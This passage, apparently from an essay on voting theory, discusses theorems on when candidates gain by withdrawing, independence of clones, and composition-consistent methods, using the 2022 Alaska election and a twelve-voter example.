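They proved that if no candidate is also a voter, only a dictatorship meets both conditions. In a dictatorship, one voter's favourite wins whatever the others prefer, at least when all the candidates or all but one stand.

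An earlier draft, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (1998), includes an example with the three ballots abc, bca and cab. The voters first choose between a and b, and the winner then faces c. They know one another's preferences and think ahead. Since c would beat a in the final vote and b would beat c, the first vote is effectively a choice between c and b, and b wins. If c withdraws, a beats b, so c gains by withdrawing if c prefers a to b.

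The theorem still holds if all candidates like themselves best. Suppose a losing candidate's withdrawal changes the winner from w to v. Because the method depends only on the voters' preferences, we can assume that this candidate prefers v to w without changing anything else, which gives the candidate a reason to withdraw. So under a stable method, no loser's withdrawal can change the result. The rest of the proof applies Arrow's theorem to profiles in which all voters have the same three candidates at the top, and shows that the same voter must be the dictator everywhere.

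Dutta and colleagues find that if some candidates also vote, there are methods that are stable and unanimous without being dictatorial, but none of them also meets two mild conditions, a stronger form of unanimity and a very weak form of monotonicity. Most standard methods therefore fail candidate stability whether or not the candidates vote. Eraslan and McLennan, in *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures*, extend the theorem to methods that allow ties for the win. There, a stronger form of stability leads to a serial dictatorship, in which other voters can only settle what one voter leaves undecided.

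These theorems show that candidates can sometimes gain by withdrawing, but not how often. In Green-Armytage's simulations, described earlier, a losing candidate could gain this way much more often under instant-runoff voting than under minimax, even though only instant-runoff voting, of the two, is independent of clones. Independence of clones is therefore a poor guide to how often a losing candidate would gain by withdrawing.

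### When running can never hurt

Berker and colleagues avoid the theorem's conclusion by restricting candidates' preferences. They define the distance between two candidates as the size of the smallest clone set containing both, minus one, counting the full set of candidates as a clone set. They assume that candidates are happier the closer the winner is to them, and unhappiest if nobody stands.

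In the twelve-voter profile, the clones a1 and a2 are at distance 1 from each other and distance 3 from both b and c. Plurality elects b when all four candidates stand. If a2 withdraws, a1 wins. Since a2 prefers a1 to b, a2 has a reason to withdraw under plurality.

Under a method that is independent of clones and always elects one candidate, running is a dominant strategy. This means that a candidate never does better by withdrawing, whatever the others decide. The reason is as follows:

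1. Suppose w wins when a stays out. Let K be the smallest clone set that contains both a and w.
2. If a runs instead, the members of K who are standing are still together on every ballot. A member of K would win without a, so by the group condition a member of K also wins with a. (If nobody outside K is standing, this is automatic.)
3. Every member of K is at least as close to a as w is, so running has not made the result worse for a.

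Dutta and colleagues' proof fails here because it must be free to choose the departing candidate's preferences between rivals, and in Berker and colleagues' model the ballots determine those preferences. The cycle abc, bca, cab contains no smaller clone sets, so c is at distance 2 from both a and b, does not care which of them wins, and has no reason to withdraw.

That assumption is hard to accept in elections without clear clone sets. In Alaska in 2022, some voters ranked Peltola between Palin and Begich, and others ranked Begich between Palin and Peltola. By this measure, Palin was equally far from Begich, a fellow Republican, and Peltola, a Democrat, so she should not have cared which of them won. If an election has no clone sets, the model implies that every candidate is indifferent among all the others, which makes running a dominant strategy under any method, even plurality. The two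 extremists are also a bigger problem here than in the fairness argument, because the model assumes that each would prefer the other to any moderate.

### Making the safety obvious

Candidates may not believe that running is safe even when it is. Berker and colleagues use the economist Shengwu Li's idea of an obviously dominant strategy, one whose worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any alternative.

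Running is not obviously dominant under instant-runoff voting. In the twelve-voter profile, the worst outcome for a1 after entering is that b stays out and c wins. The best outcome after withdrawing is that the others all stand and a2 wins. A worried a1 might compare these two outcomes and withdraw. The comparison is misleading because if b stays out, c wins whether or not a1 runs. But a1 has to work through the cases to see this.

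Officials can avoid this problem if the voting method is composition consistent. They can first use the ballots to choose among groups of clones, and wait to ask candidates whether they will run until the count reaches their group. In the example, they would ask a1 and a2 only after the a group had beaten b and c. If a1 then runs, the worst result is that a2 wins, which is also the best result if a1 withdraws, so running is obviously dominant. Officials only have to promise candidates that if they run, a member of their smallest clone set will win. Candidates can check this promise against the result without trusting the rest of the count.

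The procedure requires people to vote before they know who is running, which is difficult in a public election. Holding party primaries after the election, as described earlier, approximates this procedure, but only if voters would have ranked all of a party's candidates together.

Berker and colleagues note that major American parties still hold primaries to choose one nominee, even for elections that use instant-runoff voting. They suggest that parties may not be convinced that running several candidates is safe, or may care which of them wins. A party may also want to spend a limited campaign budget on one person. The Alaska election suggests a simpler explanation. Begich would have won if Palin had not run, so Republicans there had good reason to unite behind one candidate. Independence of clones did not protect them from this loss because their candidates were not clones.

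### Fair to whom?

Plurality is anonymous and neutral, so it treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, but Charlotte's entry still decides the school election. If independence of clones is a test of fairness, it must test another kind of fairness, between sides with the same support but different numbers of candidates.

Independence of clones most directly benefits a party if its voters rank its candidates together and it does not care which of them wins. The criterion protects individual candidates less. In the twelve-voter profile, a2 could fairly complain about losing to a1 under instant-runoff voting, since most voters prefer a2. A composition-consistent method would remove the grounds for this complaint.

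The 23 children who preferred either girl to Tideman have the clearest grievance, because they lost by splitting their votes between the two. Independence of clones helps them only when combined with majority rule. Other voters gain a wider choice if parties no longer have to limit themselves to one candidate.

Independence of clones is better described as a test of fairness between sides than of resistance to manipulation, because it covers both accidental and deliberate clones. A defeated primary candidate who sincerely wants to win can split the vote as effectively as a recruited one. "Resistance to manipulation" also overstates what the test shows, since a method can pass and still reward a losing candidate for withdrawing or a voter for misreporting preferences. The danger of manipulation is still a reason to give the test more weight where it is easy to nominate extra candidates and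 voters are likely to rank the clones together.
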